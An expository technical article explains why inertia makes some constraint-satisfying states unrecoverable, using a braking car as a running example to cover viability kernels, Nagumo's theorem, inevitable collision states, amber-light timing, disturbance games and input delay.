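# Which Safety Constraints Can Be Guaranteed for Dynamical Systems with Inertia

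## Why momentum makes some safe-looking states unsafe

A dynamical system is anything whose condition changes over time according to a rule, such as a pendulum, a ship under way or a car on a road. Safety constraints are rules about conditions a system must never enter, such as an aircraft touching a hillside or a car hitting a wall. Because these machines have inertia, the forces from their engines, brakes and rudders take time to change their velocity, so their current motion limits what they can do over the next few seconds. A machine can therefore be well within its safety constraints now and still be unable to avoid violating them later.

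The simplest case is a car heading straight for a wall. Let d be its distance from the wall, v its speed, and a the strongest deceleration its brakes can produce. Under full braking the speed falls by a every second, so it reaches zero after v/a seconds, and it averages v/2 on the way down. The car therefore covers

v/2 × v/a = v²/(2a)

before it stops. At 20 m/s (72 km/h), with brakes good for 8 m/s², the stop takes 2.5 seconds and 25 metres. At 30 m/s it takes 3.75 seconds and 56 metres. Half as much speed again more than doubles the distance, because the speed enters as a square.

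If the car is 20 metres from the wall and approaching it at 20 m/s, it has not yet violated the constraint, but it can no longer avoid a collision. Full braking is its best option, and it would still hit the wall about 1.4 seconds later at 9 m/s. LaValle (2020), in *The region of inevitable collision*, gives a more extreme example, a vehicle 2 metres from a wall at 100 km/h. With the brakes just described, full braking would reduce the impact speed by only about 2 km/h. The title refers to the set of all states from which a collision is unavoidable. The distance this region extends from the wall grows with the square of the speed. If the controller could set the vehicle's velocity directly, the region would shrink to the wall itself.

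The calculation is simple when the car can only brake in a straight line. On a wider road, the car might swerve round a small obstacle it could not stop for, so its direction of travel matters too. LaValle also imagines a small aeroplane that flies into a cave of winding corridors. It may fly for some time without touching anything, but perhaps no manoeuvre can prevent a crash once it is inside. If so, the doomed region includes the whole cave and every state outside from which the plane can no longer avoid the entrance.

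### The terms, on one car

The *state* of a system is the set of numbers that determines its future, given its inputs. The car's state consists of d and v. A photograph shows d but not v, so a car that can no longer stop in time can still look safe in one. The *control input* is what the controller can set instantly, here the acceleration, which ranges from full braking to the engine's maximum. The bound on the input matters as much as the inertia, because with unlimited braking the car could stop in time from any distance.

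The *constraint set* contains every state that the rule allows at this instant. For the car, this is every state with d ≥ 0, whatever the speed, if we count coming to rest with the bumper just touching the wall as a stop. A state is *recoverable* if some admissible input keeps the system inside the constraint set for all future time. It is *unrecoverable* if every admissible input eventually leads to a violation, even if the state itself is still in the constraint set. For this car, the border between recoverable and unrecoverable states is d = v²/16. The car needs about 14 metres to stop from 15 m/s and 25 metres from 20 m/s, so at 20 metres from the wall its state is recoverable at the lower speed but not at the higher one.

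Roboticists and control engineers have several names for this gap. *Human-AI Safety* (2024) treats it as the fundamental problem of safety-critical control. *The Safety Filter* (Hsu, Hu and Fisac, 2023), a review of the field, warns that the constraint set is in general not a safe set, and gives the example of a drone that has hit nothing but is flying at an obstacle too fast to avoid it. The robotics paper *Inevitable collision states* defines the states from which a collision is unavoidable for moving obstacles as well as fixed ones, so the state must include where the obstacles are and how they move.

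In the broad sense, a state is recoverable if the system can avoid collision forever from that state, even if it can do little else. LaValle gives the example of a car that cannot reverse and has driven into a dead-end alley. It will never get out, but its state is recoverable because it can stop and stay stopped. *Recoverability, Not Invariance* (Berrueta, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) uses a narrower definition, in which a state is recoverable only if one particular trusted fallback is certain to bring the robot back from it. If that fallback is braking, a car that can still swerve clear of an obstacle but can no longer stop in time is recoverable in the broad sense but not in the narrower one.

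A *disturbance* is any influence that the controller does not choose. Hsu and colleagues combine wind, motor wear and modelling error into one term. Suppose the car is on a road that may be damp, so full braking slows it at anywhere between 6 and 8 m/s². The stopping distance at 20 m/s could then be as long as 33 metres. A state 30 metres out was recoverable on the dry road, but now it is recoverable only if the tyres have enough grip, so it has to be treated as unrecoverable if safety must be guaranteed.

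Other people can also be disturbances. On 23 January 2026 an automated Waymo car struck a nine-year-old crossing the street in a Santa Monica school zone, according to a preliminary notice from the US accident investigator, NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026). The US road-safety regulator, NHTSA (2026), records that the child ran out from behind a double-parked SUV and suffered minor injuries. Waymo, the operator, says in *a commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) that the car braked hard, from about 17 mph to under 6 mph, before contact. The car in the running example needs 3.6 metres to stop from 17 mph, and it has used about 3.2 of them by the time it slows to 6 mph. If the Waymo car braked equally hard, it was less than half a metre short of stopping when it hit the child. A moment earlier, its position and speed would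 have looked unremarkable, but they were only part of the state, which also included the child behind the SUV.

A *safety filter* sits between a controller and the machine and changes the controller's commands only when they would endanger the guarantee. Suppose the car is 28 metres from the wall at 20 m/s, the filter acts ten times a second, and the controller keeps commanding constant speed. The car needs 25 metres to stop. The first command would leave it 26 metres from the wall, so the filter lets the command through. The next would leave it at 24 metres, so the filter brakes fully instead, and the car stops one metre from the wall. A filter that checked only the constraint set would not intervene until the car was about 2 metres from the wall, where full braking would reduce its speed by less than 1 m/s before impact.

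The filter in this example requires the set of all recoverable states, called the viability kernel. A formula gives this set for one car and one wall, but no formula is known for most machines, so designers use a smaller set of states that they can guarantee are recoverable. Some such set is usually easy to find. Hsu and colleagues point out that in static surroundings, a robot that is standing still without touching anything can stay safe forever by never moving. It is harder to find a set large enough for the machine to do its job.

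### What a guarantee promises

A guarantee states that a constraint will hold from certain states, under certain assumptions, for a certain length of time. If the car starts from any state with d ≥ v²/16 and brakes fully, it will never hit the wall, provided the brakes deliver 8 m/s² on demand and the wall doesn't move. Without all three parts, the claim is not definite. According to Hsu and colleagues, a guarantee only sets out conditions under which a specified kind of failure will not happen. They say critics misread this when they object, as they sometimes do, that engineers who seek guarantees are chasing absolute safety. Brunke, Greeff and colleagues (2021) similarly argue in *Safe Learning in Robotics* that a guarantee can come only from the assumptions and structure written into the problem.

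The strongest guarantees hold for all time against every disturbance the assumptions allow. On the road that may be damp, the car has such a guarantee from every state with d ≥ v²/12, so at 20 m/s it needs at least 33 metres.

If the assumptions exclude disturbances, the distance drops back to 25 metres. This guarantee also holds for all time, but it leaves no margin for error. If the car starts braking at exactly 25 metres and the road allows a deceleration of only 7.9 m/s² instead of 8, it hits the wall at about 2 m/s.

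Other guarantees cover only a finite time, and for a machine with inertia a short guarantee can be worthless. The doomed car, 20 metres from the wall at 20 m/s, can avoid hitting it for one second. But even under full braking, it is then 4 metres from the wall, still moving at 12 m/s, and needs another 9 metres to stop. *Sampling-Based Safety Filter with Probabilistic Restrictiveness Guarantee* (Park, Sung and Ahn, 2026) states that filters that fall back on braking must look ahead for longer than the stopping time under maximum braking, which is 2.5 seconds in this case. A plan that ends with the car at rest can then continue indefinitely, because the car can stay there. Even that may fail where obstacles move, since one can hit a parked car. The robotics paper *Safe Motion using Viability Kernels* states that permanent safety is out of reach in general, but obtains it in two special cases.

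The remaining kind of guarantee holds only with a stated probability. A probability of safety per step or per trip is a much weaker guarantee than the same probability over the machine's whole future. If each approach to the wall carries an independent 1 in 10,000 risk of a crash, the chance of at least one crash over 10,000 approaches is about 63 per cent.

Wu, Ong and Xue (2026), in *PAC Infinite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Probabilistic Distributions*, studied systems that move in discrete steps under independent random disturbances, where any disturbance in a known bounded range can occur. They proved that such a system has a positive chance of staying in a bounded safe region for ever, from at least one starting state, exactly when the region contains a set that no allowed disturbance can push the system out of. Without such a set, some finite sequence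 of disturbances leads out of the region from every state, and in unlimited time such a sequence eventually occurs. For the car, the set could be the states in which it is parked short of the wall, and chance affects only whether it reaches them. Wu and colleagues use this result to certify systems from a finite sample of disturbances. They state a confidence that the sample was not misleading and, given that, a probability that the system stays safe.

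Engineers disagree about whether to prefer worst-case or probabilistic guarantees. *Probabilistic Control Barrier Functions* (2025) argues against worst-case guarantees because most work on safe control assumes disturbances with known bounds, which are uncommon in practice, and designing for them makes machines too cautious. Hsu and colleagues accept probabilistic guarantees for a robot vacuum cleaner, which may bump into things if it does so rarely enough. They are warier about cars, because the events that kill people are often improbable ones that a statistical assessment can miss, and because a probabilistic guarantee permits some failures even when every assumption is true. Both kinds of guarantee depend on information from outside the mathematics: a bound on the disturbances for worst-case guarantees, and knowledge of how the disturbances behave for probabilistic ones.

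The best guarantee, when it is achievable, is that the system stays safe for all time against every allowed disturbance. The weaker guarantees cannot all be ranked by strength. For example, staying safe for ten seconds in any wind does not imply staying safe forever in still air, or vice versa.

### Why learned controllers raise the stakes

An engineer who writes a braking rule by hand can point to the line that makes the car brake at 25 metres, but a learned controller has no such line. It is usually a neural network, a large set of numbers adjusted by training, either by imitating examples or by trial and error against a score (reinforcement learning). Engineers generally find out whether the network brakes in time from a given state by running it, and there are far too many states to test them all. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026) tabulates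 the guarantees that come with each family of learning methods, and lists "none intrinsic" for reinforcement learning without a model of the machine.

Learned controllers also tend to be used where safety is hardest to guarantee. Berrueta and colleagues cite drones that outrace human champions and cars that drive at the limit of tyre grip, and note that models are least reliable and data is scarce in these conditions.

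One way to get a learned controller to respect a constraint is to penalise violations during training. Brunke and colleagues place this on the lowest of their three levels of safety, where constraints are encouraged but nothing is guaranteed about any particular run. Another is to leave the learned controller as it is and put a safety filter after it. The guarantee then comes from the filter and holds whatever the network outputs, so nobody has to understand the network to rely on it. But according to *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026), the guarantee is no better than what the designers built into the filter: a model of the machine, some assumptions about how wrong that model may be, and a set of states they took to be safe.

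### What different kinds of evidence can establish

A theorem can settle a question about a model for every state and every allowed disturbance, but it can't show that a real car behaves like the model. A machine-checked proof, in which software verifies each step, has the same limit, but it makes an undetected human error in the reasoning much less likely. This is very useful when the argument has thousands of cases.

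When no formula gives the recoverable states of a particular machine, numerical computation can map them. At best the result is a set with a proven margin of error, but often it is only an approximation. Lunardi, Fontanari and colleagues (2026) warn in *Beyond Terminal Constraints* that the usual guarantees no longer hold if the machine cannot stay inside the computed set.

Experiments with learning agents measure how often a controller breaks a constraint under conditions the experimenters chose. One crash can refute a claim that the controller is safe, but no number of successful runs can prove it. The same is true of tests and service records of real machines, though these also test the assumptions, since the brakes, the road and the sensors are real. The failure rate they can rule out depends on the number of trials. A thousand independent stops without a failure support, at 95 per cent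 confidence, a failure rate below about 0.3 per cent, and only for stops like those in the test.

Accident investigations can establish which assumption was false on the day, sometimes in great detail, but they provide little evidence about how often anything happens.

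## The exact set of recoverable states

The border d = v²/16 comes from the stopping distance of one car in front of one wall. Other machines and rules need a more general test, and the mathematician Mitio Nagumo published one in 1942. Engineers can use it to determine whether a system can stay in a given set of states forever by checking only the set's border.

### Nagumo's theorem

We can treat the state as a moving point. For the car, this point is (d, v). The distance shrinks at rate v and the speed changes at rate u, the car's acceleration, so the point's velocity is (−v, u). A point strictly inside a set must reach the edge before it can leave, so we only need to check how it moves at the edge.

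Reynaud, Maghenem and colleagues (2025), in *Nagumo Theorem For Constrained Differential Inclusions*, give the modern form. Take a system x′ = f(x), where f is continuous, and a closed set K, meaning one that includes its own edge. From every state in K there is a motion that stays in K if and only if

f(x) ∈ T_K(x) for every x on the edge of K.

Here T_K(x) is the contingent cone, the set of directions that do not point out of K at x. Formally, w is in T_K(x) if there are step lengths tᵢ shrinking to zero and directions wᵢ approaching w such that every point x + tᵢwᵢ lies in K. On a smooth edge, the cone contains the directions that point inwards or run along the edge. At a convex corner, it is a wedge.

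One half of the theorem is easy, because a system whose velocity points out of K immediately leaves it. The other half is harder because a velocity tangent to a curved edge might still carry the system out. *The Method of Characteristics Revisited* (Aubin, 1999) proves this half by building the motion from short straight steps, adjusted to keep the path in K, and then letting the steps shrink.

In each state x, a machine with a controller has a set F(x) of possible velocities, one for every admissible input. The controller can keep the state inside a closed set only if, at every point on the set's boundary, at least one velocity in F(x) does not point out of the set. This condition is also sufficient under mild assumptions, which the car meets. F(x) must vary continuously with x, and it must be closed, bounded and convex in every state. A set that meets the boundary condition is called controlled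 invariant. A much stricter condition is that no velocity in F(x) points out of the set at any boundary point, in which case the system cannot leave the set whatever the controller does.

Engineers usually describe a set by a function h that is nonnegative inside it and zero on the edge. The test is then whether, wherever h = 0, some admissible input makes the rate of change of h at least zero. Konda, Ames and Coogan point out in *Characterizing Safety* that this version works only if the gradient of h is nonzero on the edge. Their counterexample is a point that moves left at constant speed, x′ = −1, with h = x³. The point leaves the set x ≥ 0 as soon as it reaches zero, but the rate of change of x³ there is zero, so the set appears to pass the test. An engineer who wrote the wall constraint as d³ ≥ 0 instead of d ≥ 0 would wrongly conclude, for the same reason, that the car is safe at any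 distance and any speed.

### Which constraints pass the test

When written properly, the wall constraint d ≥ 0 fails. On its edge, d is zero and changes at the rate −v, so at any positive speed the car is moving into the wall. The acceleration u does not appear in that rate, so stronger brakes would make no difference. Edge points pass only if the car is at rest or backing away.

A speed limit is different because the controller directly chooses u, the rate at which speed changes. At the limit of v ≤ 30 m/s, it can set u to zero or below, provided the actuators can overcome whatever else pushes the machine. On a 10 per cent downhill slope, gravity adds about 1 m/s², which a car that can brake at 8 m/s² easily overcomes. A lorry whose overheated brakes manage only 0.5 m/s² cannot hold any speed limit on that hill.

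Control engineers express the difference as the relative degree of a constraint, the number of times one must differentiate the constraint before the input appears. On a machine driven by forces, a speed limit has relative degree one and a position limit has relative degree two.

| Constraint | Example for the car | Can the controller hold it as written? |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Brake no harder than 3 m/s² | Yes, from every state |
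| Speed | v ≤ 30 m/s | Yes, if the actuators can overcome gravity and other forces |
| Position | d ≥ 0 | No, it fails wherever the car is moving outwards |
| Position and speed together | d ≥ 2v, a two-second gap | Only at speeds where the brakes are strong enough |
| Moving limit | A wall that rolls towards the car | It depends on the speed relative to the limit |

A limit on the input is the easiest constraint to satisfy, but it makes the other constraints harder to satisfy. If the car's braking is limited to 3 m/s² for passenger comfort, its stopping distance from 20 m/s rises from 25 metres to 67.

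A cautious rule can still fail the test, as the two-second gap does. At 20 m/s it keeps the car 40 metres from the wall, well over the 25 metres it needs to stop. But when the car is exactly two seconds away, its distance to the wall shrinks at rate v, so the required distance, 2v, must shrink at least as fast. That takes a deceleration of v/2, which at 20 m/s is 10 m/s², and the brakes give only 8. From there, the car can keep the gap only if it is travelling at 16 m/s or less. To keep the gap while slowing from 20 m/s, it must be braking fully by 41 metres from the wall, one metre before it reaches the rule's limit.

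Limits that mix position and speed are still useful, because the input appears in them after one differentiation. *State Feedback Controllers with Operational Constraints* (2025) builds on this by proving a lemma that a quantity of higher relative degree can be kept within its limit by constraining a combination of the quantity and its rates of change. The lemma applies to a system whose controller is already in place, so the designer must still check that the actuators can enforce the combined limit. A speed limit that starts at a signpost also mixes position and speed. If the limit drops from 30 to 20 m/s, the car has to begin braking 31 metres before the sign.

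When the limit moves, the test has to account for its motion. *Temporal viability regulation for control affine systems* (2018) develops the theory for vehicles under constraints that change with time. Suppose the wall moves towards the car at 5 m/s. They close at 25 m/s, so the car needs 25²/16, or 39 metres, and it must then reverse at 5 m/s for as long as the wall keeps moving. If the car cannot reverse that fast, no state in front of the wall is recoverable.

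### The viability kernel of a mass between two walls

If a constraint set fails the test, only part of it can be guaranteed: the recoverable states, or in Aubin's term the viability kernel.

The kernel is itself a set that a controller can hold. *Optimal Control of a SIR Epidemic With ICU Constraints and Target Objectives* (2021), which applies the theory to an epidemic and the capacity of intensive-care wards, gives the argument. From any state in the kernel, some motion never breaks the constraint. Every later state on that motion is also in the kernel, because the rest of the motion never breaks the constraint either. Any other set that a controller can hold inside the constraint set must lie within the kernel, because each of its states also starts a motion that never breaks the constraint. The kernel is therefore the largest safe set.

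The set of recoverable states can also be empty. A car that faces a wall and must not drive slower than 5 m/s will eventually hit the wall or slow below that speed, from any starting point. Aubin uses the term *repeller* for a set that every motion leaves in finite time.

For a mass between two walls, the kernel has an exact formula. Let the walls be at −L and L, and let x be the mass's position and v its velocity. The controller can choose any acceleration between −a and a. Suppose the mass is moving right, so v is positive. Even under full braking, it travels another v²/(2a) before stopping, so if x + v²/(2a) is greater than L, it must hit the right-hand wall. If the sum is no greater than L, full braking stops the mass in time, and it can then stay at rest. The left-hand wall doesn't matter, because the mass is moving away from it.

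The kernel therefore consists of the states between the walls that satisfy

x + v²/(2a) ≤ L when v > 0, and x − v²/(2a) ≥ −L when v < 0.

On a track 50 metres long (L = 25), with the car's acceleration limit of 8 m/s² in both directions, the highest recoverable speed in the middle of the track is 20 m/s. Right next to the left-hand wall, a mass moving away from the wall can recover from speeds up to 28 m/s. Above that speed, it can't recover from anywhere on the track. A mass moving right at 20 m/s can recover only if it is in the left half of the track, while at 10 m/s it can recover from anywhere in the first 44 metres.

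Nagumo's test allows only full braking on the curved part of the edge. Let h = L − x − v²/(2a). Its rate of change is −v(1 + u/a), which is zero if u = −a and negative for any weaker braking. Under full braking, the state slides along the curve until the mass stops at the wall. Inside the kernel, any input is admissible for the moment. A safety filter that uses the exact kernel therefore interferes as little as possible, but when it does interfere, it brakes as hard as it can.

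Simpler sets tend to leave out recoverable states or fail to be controlled invariant. *A Forward Reachability Perspective on Control Barrier Functions and Discount Factors* (2023) compares several candidate sets for this system, with the acceleration limit set to 1. One of them, a disc in the plane of position and velocity, is not controlled invariant. On the edge of a disc centred on the origin, a mass at position x moving right needs a deceleration of at least x to stay inside, so the brakes are too weak wherever x is above 1. The region between two full-braking parabolas is controlled invariant, but it is smaller than the kernel because it leaves out states such as the fast start beside the left-hand wall. *Generalizations of Backup Control Barrier Functions* (van Wijk, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses the same system as a benchmark because its kernel is known exactly, and plots the kernel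 next to the sets certified by the paper's own method to show how much they leave out.

### Brakes that take time to build up

So far the brakes have reached full force instantly, but real brakes take time to build up pressure. Suppose the deceleration can grow by at most j each second, a limit on what engineers call jerk, and the car starts with no braking.

The deceleration reaches its maximum a after a/j seconds. Over that time the speed falls by a²/(2j), and the car covers va/j − a³/(6j²). From then on it brakes at a constant rate from the reduced speed. Adding the two distances gives

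v²/(2a) + va/(2j) − a³/(24j²).

With j = 16 m/s³, the example car takes half a second to reach its full braking of 8 m/s². In that time it covers 9.7 metres and slows from 20 to 18 m/s. It then needs another 20.2 metres to stop, for a total of 29.9 metres. Most of the extra distance comes from the middle term, which is the distance the car would cover in half the build-up time without slowing. The formula applies if the car is going fast enough to reach full braking before it stops, which here means above 2 m/s.

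If the designers ignored the build-up and let the car start braking 25 metres from the wall, five metres too late, it would hit the wall at almost 9 m/s.

The set of recoverable states also gains a dimension, the car's current deceleration. Distance and speed no longer determine whether the car can stop, because a car already braking hard at 26 metres can stop, while one at the same speed that has not started braking cannot. The relative degree of the wall constraint rises from two to three. The curve d = v²/16 now fails Nagumo's test for a car whose brakes are not yet fully on, just as d = 0 failed before, because the controller cannot instantly change how fast the state approaches the boundary.

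### Inevitable collision states

Roboticists described the same boundary by defining the states to avoid. If the constraint is never to touch an obstacle, the states from which a collision is unavoidable, described in Fraichard and Asama's *Inevitable collision states* and LaValle's *The region of inevitable collision*, are exactly those outside the viability kernel. Martinez-Gomez and Fraichard (2008), in *An Efficient and Generic 2D Inevitable Collision State-Checker*, note the connection and mention a third name, the obstacle shadow. The name fits LaValle's drawing for obstacles on a line, where the region extends from an obstacle only on the side from which the vehicle approaches. A vehicle that is past the obstacle and moving away is safe from it at any speed.

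The robotics literature adds a way to check a state one manoeuvre at a time. Parthasarathi and Fraichard (2007), in *An Inevitable Collision State-Checker for a Car-Like Vehicle*, set out the rules. Fix one manoeuvre φ for all future time, such as braking to a halt in a straight line. A state is bad for φ if following φ from there leads to a collision with any obstacle, so with several obstacles Bᵢ the bad states for φ are the union of those for each obstacle. A collision is inevitable only if the state is bad for every manoeuvre, which means taking an intersection:

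ICS(B) = ⋂_φ ⋃ᵢ ICS(Bᵢ, φ).

There are infinitely many manoeuvres, so nobody can check them all, but checking a short list errs on the safe side. If one manoeuvre on the list avoids every obstacle for ever, the state is recoverable. If they all fail, there may still be an escape that is not on the list, in which case a vehicle that relies on the check will be more cautious than it has to be. With a very poor list, the vehicle would treat almost every state as unrecoverable.

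Parthasarathi and Fraichard therefore ask which manoeuvres to include. Braking works against fixed obstacles because two objects with no relative velocity never collide unless they are already touching. Stopping is not enough for moving objects, so for each one they add an imitating manoeuvre, in which the robot matches the object's velocity and then copies its motion. This assumes that the robot can move as the object does and that the object's future motion is known. Even without moving objects, the exact set is difficult to compute quickly for a simple model of a steered vehicle in a moderately cluttered scene, according to *Determining the Nonexistence of Evasive Trajectories for Collision Avoidance Systems*.

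The order of the two operations in the formula matters. Working out the inevitable collision states for each obstacle separately and then merging them gives the wrong answer, because a state may allow an escape from each obstacle alone but not from both. Althoff, Brand and colleagues (2011), in *Computing unions of inevitable collision states and increasing safety to unexpected obstacles*, give this as one reason the method takes so much computation, since the calculation has to start over when a new object appears. They propose a modified calculation that can add obstacles one at a time.

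### Two guarantees that do not combine

Suppose the car from the running example is 30 metres from the wall, travelling at 20 m/s in a single lane. A lorry 10 metres behind it, also travelling at 20 m/s, now starts to brake at 4 m/s² and will travel 50 metres before it stops.

The car could brake fully and stop with 5 metres to spare if there were no lorry, or drive on without the lorry ever reaching it if there were no wall. With both, a collision is certain, because the lorry needs 50 metres to stop and there are only 40 metres of road between it and the wall, part of which the car takes up. In terms of the last formula, braking is bad because of the lorry, imitating the lorry is bad because of the wall, and every option in between is also bad.

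If the lorry had been 20 metres behind (not counting the car's own length), both vehicles would have had just enough road to stop. But the car would have had to use all of its 30 metres, for example by braking at 6.7 m/s². Braking at the full 8 m/s² would be the best response to the wall alone, but the car would stop 5 metres short of the wall, and if it stayed there, the lorry would hit it.

Unions of controlled invariant sets are controlled invariant, but intersections need not be. If a state belongs to either of two such sets, the controller can use the strategy that keeps the state in that set, and therefore in the union. The viability kernel is the union of all the controlled invariant sets inside the constraint set. An intersection can fail to be controlled invariant when the two sets require different inputs at the same moment, as the wall and the lorry do. If a single controller keeps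 both sets invariant, it also keeps their intersection invariant.

A designer can therefore add a fallback manoeuvre, such as a swerve, much more easily than another constraint. The new manoeuvre can enlarge the set of states known to be safe but never shrink it, and the old proofs remain valid. After adding a constraint, the designer has to check whether a single strategy satisfies all the constraints, which proofs for the separate constraints do not show.

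### The amber light

*The Problem of the Amber Signal Light in Traffic Flow* (Gazis, Herman and Maradudin, 1960) analyses the constraint that a car must not be in a junction when the light is red. When the light turns amber, the driver can either stop before the line or clear the far side in time. A badly timed light can make both impossible.

Let v be the car's speed, x its distance from the stopping line, δ the driver's reaction time and a* the hardest deceleration that is safe and comfortable. The driver can stop if x is at least

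x_c = vδ + v²/(2a*).

Let τ be the length of the amber and W the width of the junction plus the length of the car. Without speeding up, the driver can clear the junction if x is at most

x₀ = vτ − W.

If x₀ is smaller than x_c, a driver between the two distances when the light changes is in the dilemma zone and can neither stop nor clear the intersection in time.

Gazis and colleagues work an example at 45 mph, which happens to be very close to the running car's 20 m/s. They assume a one-second reaction, a deceleration of 16 ft/s² (4.9 m/s²) and 80 feet for the junction and the car together. The critical distance x_c is then 202 feet, or 62 metres. With an amber of 3 seconds, x₀ would be only 36 metres, and the dilemma zone would be 26 metres long. A longer amber does not change the stopping distance, but every extra second moves x₀ back by another 20 metres. The zone is empty once the amber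 lasts

τ_min = δ + v/(2a*) + W/v,

which is 4.28 seconds here. From then on, the states from which the driver can stop and those from which the driver can clear the junction overlap, and their union covers the whole approach.

Since a* is a comfortable limit, some drivers in the zone could still stop by braking harder. If the car in the running example brakes at 8 m/s², with the same reaction time, the critical distance falls to 45 metres. A 3-second amber would still leave about 9 metres of road from which the driver could not stop in time even at this braking rate. Accelerating would not help much. Gazis and colleagues estimated that a good car of the time could accelerate at only 0.08 g at 65 mph, and a driver already at the speed limit would have to exceed it.

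They also timed real signals. In 13 of the 15 cases with a calculated minimum, the amber was too short even on their most lenient assumptions, that drivers react in 0.75 seconds and brake at half of g. They describe such braking as a very hard stop. On Woodward Avenue at 11 Mile, where the limit was 45 mph, the amber lasted 3.44 seconds but needed to last at least 4.25. They had also heard of a California junction with an amber of about 1.5 seconds, where a driver got a ticket for being in the junction on red.

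The formula guarantees that a driver can either stop or clear the junction, but only for the speed and vehicle used in the calculation. A 60-foot lorry travelling at 45 mph needs another 0.7 seconds to clear the junction, even if it brakes as well as a car. Slow drivers can also need a longer amber because they take longer to cross. At 15 mph, the minimum in the same example is 5.3 seconds. In a later review, Liu, Herman and Gazis (1996) showed that a slower driver in this position can still clear the junction when the amber is set for the speed limit, but only by accelerating to the limit or beyond.

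*Driver Response to the Amber Phase of Traffic Signals* reports observations at five junctions in three speed zones and finds no support for the common objection that drivers would learn to treat a longer amber as more green. Five junctions are a small sample, but there was even less evidence for the objection. If drivers did respond this way, longer ambers would defeat their purpose, because drivers who could have stopped would enter the junction too late to clear it.

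## What disturbances, delay and limited sight take away

The recoverable sets in the previous section are exact only if the controller has an exact measurement of the state, its commands take effect immediately, and no disturbance acts on the machine. When one of these assumptions fails, the controller can guarantee safety from fewer states, and sometimes from none.

### Safety as a game

If there is no disturbance, a state is recoverable when some sequence of inputs keeps the system safe. Otherwise, the controller must be able to do this for every disturbance the assumptions allow, so engineers model the disturbance as an opponent in a game. *Differential Games II* (Isaacs, 1954), a RAND Corporation memorandum, defined this kind of game, in which two players with opposite aims continuously steer the same system.

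*A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems* (2017) sets up safety as such a game. The outcome is the smallest margin by which the system ever satisfies the constraint, which for the car is its closest distance to the wall. The controller maximizes this margin and the disturbance minimizes it. V(x) is the outcome from state x when both play optimally, and the controller can guarantee safety from exactly the states with V(x) ≥ 0. Engineers find V by solving a Hamilton–Jacobi equation, usually by computer.

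Bernhard (2015), in *Pursuit-Evasion Games and Zero-sum Two-person Differential Games*, stresses that these games need closed-loop strategies, which respond to the current state instead of following a fixed schedule. Suppose a disturbance can accelerate the mass between the two walls by up to 2 m/s² in either direction. A controller that watches the mass can push back, but a fixed schedule of inputs can't respond. Under any such schedule, a constant full push to the right and a constant full push to the left lead to positions that are 2t² metres apart after t seconds. After 5 seconds the gap is 50 metres, the full length of the track, so by then at least one of the two pushes has driven the mass into a wall.

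The result can also depend on who moves first. Suppose the car has to swerve left or right round a pedestrian, who also steps left or right. The controller can guarantee avoiding the pedestrian if it sees the step before it chooses, but not if the pedestrian moves second. *Real-Time Control for Autonomous Racing Based on Viability Theory* (2017) therefore distinguishes two sets, the discriminating kernel, in which the controller knows the disturbance's current action, and the leadership kernel, in which it doesn't.

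In continuous time the order is harder to pin down, because a controller that always sees the state notices a push as soon as it has any effect. Kaynama, Mitchell and colleagues (2013), in *Scalable Safety-Preserving Robust Control Synthesis for Continuous-Time Linear Systems*, use the standard solution, a non-anticipative disturbance. It may depend on everything the controller has done so far but on nothing the controller will do later. Formally, if two input signals agree up to time s, the disturbance's responses to them must also agree up to s. For a constraint set K and a time horizon τ, the discriminating kernel is then

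Disc(K) = {x₀ in K : for every non-anticipative disturbance there is a feedback control that keeps x(t) in K for all t from 0 to τ}.

If the disturbance is always zero, this set is the viability kernel. Over unlimited time, this set is the largest one in which a controller can keep the system despite any allowed disturbance.

The order of moves makes no difference to the car in front of the wall. Full braking is the best input whatever the push, and a push towards the wall is the worst disturbance whatever the braking. If the push can reach w, the brakes can only be relied on for a − w, and the border of the kernel becomes

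d = v²/(2(a − w)).

With w = 2 m/s², the car needs 33.3 metres to stop from 20 m/s, the same as on the damp road. The distance grows to 50 metres for a push of 4 m/s², 100 metres for 6 and 200 metres for 7. At 8 m/s² the brakes only cancel the push, so every state in which the car is moving towards the wall is unsafe. Any stronger push would drive even a parked car into the wall, so the kernel is empty.

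When no push comes, the guarantee restricts the car less than these distances suggest. A filter that allows for a push of 2 m/s² starts braking 33.3 metres from the wall. Without the push, full braking slows the car faster than the border requires, so the filter can ease off to 6 m/s² and still let the car roll right up to the wall. The car brakes earlier and more gently, but it can still use the last 8 metres.

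### Delay, sampling and measurement error

If the brakes respond r seconds after the controller detects a hazard, the delay adds vr metres, just as a driver's reaction time did at the amber light. The distance needed is then

vr + v²/(2a).

At 20 m/s, a half-second delay adds 10 metres to the stopping distance, for a total of 35 metres. Some formal rules for automated cars prescribe the reaction time to use in this calculation.

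As with brakes that take time to build up, position and speed alone no longer determine the car's future, so the filter must also store the commands that have not yet taken effect. If the delay is known, the filter can use these commands to predict the state in which its next command will start to act, and apply the safety condition to that predicted state. *Integral Control Barrier Functions with Input Delay* (2026) develops this approach for nonlinear systems with limits on states and inputs. The car still needs its extra 10 metres, but the filter can command braking early enough to allow for them. A disturbance makes the prediction less accurate. After half a second, a push of up to 2 m/s² could leave the car 0.25 metres closer to the wall than predicted and moving 1 m/s faster.

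An unknown delay is harder to handle, because the designer doesn't know how many steps will pass before a command affects the constraint. In *Predictive Control Barrier Functions for Discrete-Time Linear Systems with Unmodeled Delays*, Paredes Salazar, Usevitch and Goel (2025) make the filter predict several steps ahead, assuming the input stays constant over those steps. If the prediction extends far enough, it includes the command's effect, and a single inequality is enough to choose a safe command.

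In one simulation, a mass responded to commands one step late, and the filter did not account for the delay. The mass stayed within its position and speed limits with a look-ahead of three steps, but not with a look-ahead of one. In another simulation, the filter for a two-rotor aircraft did not account for the time the aircraft takes to tilt. A look-ahead of 0.04 seconds was too short, but 0.1 seconds horizontally and 0.4 seconds vertically was enough.

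These results don't guarantee safety for a machine like the car. Paredes Salazar and colleagues point out that the system in their theory, which holds each input for the whole look-ahead, is not equivalent to the real one, which updates its input at every step. Their filter can also require inputs of any size, including ones larger than real brakes could deliver. The designer still needs an upper bound on the delay to know that it is shorter than the look-ahead.

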